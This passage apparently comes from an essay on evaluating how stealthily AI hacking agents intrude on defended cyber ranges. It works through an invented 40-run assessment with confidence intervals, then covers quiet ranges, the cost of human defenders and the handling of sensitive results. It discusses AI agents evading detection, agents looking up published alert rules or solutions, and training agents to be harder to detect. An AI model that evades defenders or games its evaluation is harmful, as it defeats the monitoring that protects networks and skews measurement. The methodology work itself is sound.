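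If the script escapes recognition as often as the new model does, the defence is too weak to measure the model's stealth. In *ZERO-APT*, a fixed script succeeded in only 20 of 100 runs against the second of the three defenders, because the defender's detection rules soon matched the script. That defender could at least catch a predictable intruder. On Zero Energy, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the range showed that the Astra models were better at breaking in. It could not compare the models' stealth because it had no defenders who might have recognized them.

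### An invented assessment of 40 runs

Suppose assessors run one AI model 40 times against the same defended range. Every run starts outside the network, and the control team supplies a user account if the model hasn't got in by the deadline.

| What happened at entry | Runs | Reached the flag unrecognized |
|---|---|---|
| Got in unrecognized | 12 | 3 (25%) |
| Recognized and stopped | 8 | 0 |
| Stalled and received an account | 20 | 10 (50%) |
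| All runs | 40 | 13 (32.5%) |

The model carried out the whole attack unaided and unrecognized in 3 of 40 runs, or 7.5%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval, which suits small samples, is about 3% to 20%. This success rate is the relevant one for readers concerned about an attack from the internet.

An assessor who ignored the leg-ups would report 13 successes in 40 runs, or 32.5%. That is more than four times the unaided rate of 7.5%, because ten of the 13 successes began with an account from the control team. The overall figure also depends on the deadline. If the control team had set an earlier one, some of the 12 runs that eventually got in unaided would have received an account instead. If five of them had, and the success rates had stayed at 25% for runs that got in unaided and 50% for runs given an account, the overall figure would have risen to about 36% with the same model and the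 same defenders.

A third assessor might try to use all the data while still accounting for entry. The model got in unaided and unrecognized in 12 of 40 runs, and 13 of the 32 runs that continued past entry reached the flag unrecognized. Multiplying the two rates gives:

12/40 × 13/32 ≈ 12%

This looks more careful because it draws on 32 runs for the second stage instead of 12, but it assumes that a model that breaks in is as likely to reach the flag as one that is given an account. The data suggest otherwise, since the rates were 25% for models that broke in and 50% for those given an account. At the pooled rate of 41%, the 12 unaided runs would have produced about five successes, but there were three.

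The difference could be real, since breaking in leaves traces that using a supplied account doesn't, or it could be chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, shows that if the true rate were the same in both groups, a split at least this unusual would occur about 27% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 25% and 50%, the assessors would need about 58 runs in each group. Only 12 in 40 runs get in unaided, so they would need more than 190 runs in all.

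Until they have those runs, the safest course is to publish 3 out of 40 as the result for unaided attacks and 10 out of 20 as a separate result for stalled runs that received an account. The second figure is easier to interpret than its equivalent in a bank test, because every run used the same model and the same defence. It may still differ from the result for a model that starts inside, because the defenders had seen hours of failed attempts by the deadline.

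Counting every unrecognized run as stealthy would be wrong. The defenders recognized the model at entry in only 8 of 40 runs, so it went unrecognized 80% of the time, but in 20 of those 32 runs it made no progress. Looking only at successful runs can also make an intruder look better than it is. In Dawson and Wood's tests, Trinity Large Thinking had the highest average stealth score in its successful runs, but it solved its task in just 47 of 115 runs.

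The human comparison may be inconclusive at this scale. If ten professionals attacked the same range once each and two succeeded unaided and unrecognized, their rate would be 20%, with an interval of about 6% to 51%. That overlaps the model's interval of 3% to 20%, so the assessors couldn't confidently say that the professionals were stealthier.

### Are ranges too quiet?

In a large bank, thousands of people mistype passwords, install odd software and log in from airports, whereas an intruder in a range may cause the only strange login of the day. Suppose analysts can examine 50 alerts a day. If a range produces ten alerts a day, five caused by the intruder, they will examine all five. If a bank produces 1,000, including the same five, analysts who picked 50 at random would have only about a 23% chance of examining any of the five. Good analysts don't pick at random, but the range still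 makes their job much easier, so a test there understates the intruder's stealth.

Other differences have the opposite effect, though the two errors can't be assumed to cancel out. Staff at a real bank know their network and may notice when one server connects to another that it doesn't normally contact. Analysts new to a range don't have that knowledge, which could make an intruder look stealthier than it would be at the bank.

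Evaluators have known about the problem for some time. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, lists poor representation of defensive monitoring among the limits of earlier hacking tests, and describes ranges with varied operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools. Even so, Zero Energy was small, with no real users and none of the old systems found on most company networks. Copying a working system's detection tools, as AISI did for its cloud platform, doesn't reproduce the daily user activity that normally triggers them.

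Assessors could add simulated users and test the same intruder at several levels of background activity. If its recognition rate barely changes, the quietness of the range matters little, but if the rate falls steeply as activity increases, results from a quiet range shouldn't be applied to a busy network. I expect a range to be more reliable for ranking intruders than for predicting how often one would go unnoticed at a particular bank. Even the ranking could change with background activity, though, because an intruder that hides among ordinary logins would benefit more from it than one that hides by doing very little.

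### Paying for human defenders

Human defenders would cost more than the AI intruder. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was $168 per successful run, so 40 such runs would cost about $6,700. At 15.4 hours each, they would also last 616 hours. Lin and colleagues give $60 an hour for a professional penetration tester. If an analyst cost the same, keeping one on duty throughout would cost about $37,000, and a realistic security team has more than one. GPT-6 Astra took nearly three times as long, so a single analyst would cost more than $100,000. Including quiet periods would multiply the staffing cost again.

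Assessors could use AI defenders for most runs and human defenders for a sample. The human sample is essential because AI defenders may miss things that people notice, and vice versa, so a model that is stealthy against one may not be stealthy against the other. Using different models as intruder and defender would also be prudent, since a model might find its own habits unusually easy or hard to detect.

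Assessors could also record the alerts from each run and show them to analysts later, mixed with recordings of quiet days. If an analyst needed an hour per recording, 40 runs would take 40 hours and cost about $2,400. Five analysts could judge every run independently for $12,000, and the differences between their judgments would show how much the result depended on who was on duty. However, analysts cannot respond to a recording. Once an analyst decides to close an account, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. The method can therefore measure the time to first recognition, but not containment or how an intruder adapts.

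### Whether the results would help attackers

A good stealth assessment would produce a list of the actions that a named security product fails to detect. Criminals would find this list useful, and so might a developer who wanted to train an agent that is harder to detect.

The banking schemes offer a workable model for reporting sensitive results. The ECB tells red teams to control the copying of their reports and keep a register of everyone who receives one. The authority can ask for a version without sensitive information, which by the ECB's definition includes anything someone could readily use to attack the bank. An AI evaluator could similarly publish the number of runs, the recognition rates, the leg-ups and a general description of the defence, and give the full record only to the product's maker and independent reviewers.

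Secrecy also protects the measurement. Agents tested by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues looked up published solutions to a practice network, and agents in a stealth range could likewise look up its alert rules if these were public. But secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating the test, which matters a good deal if the evaluator has a commercial interest in the result. Giving a few independent reviewers access would reduce this problem but not remove it.

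Dawson and Wood released their tasks, transcripts and verdicts, and argue that the mistakes that expose an attacking agent are the signals defenders should watch for. This argument is persuasive for releasing artificial tasks built around known mistakes, but weaker for releasing a record of successful evasion, particularly if the security product is still in use and its maker hasn't fixed the gap.
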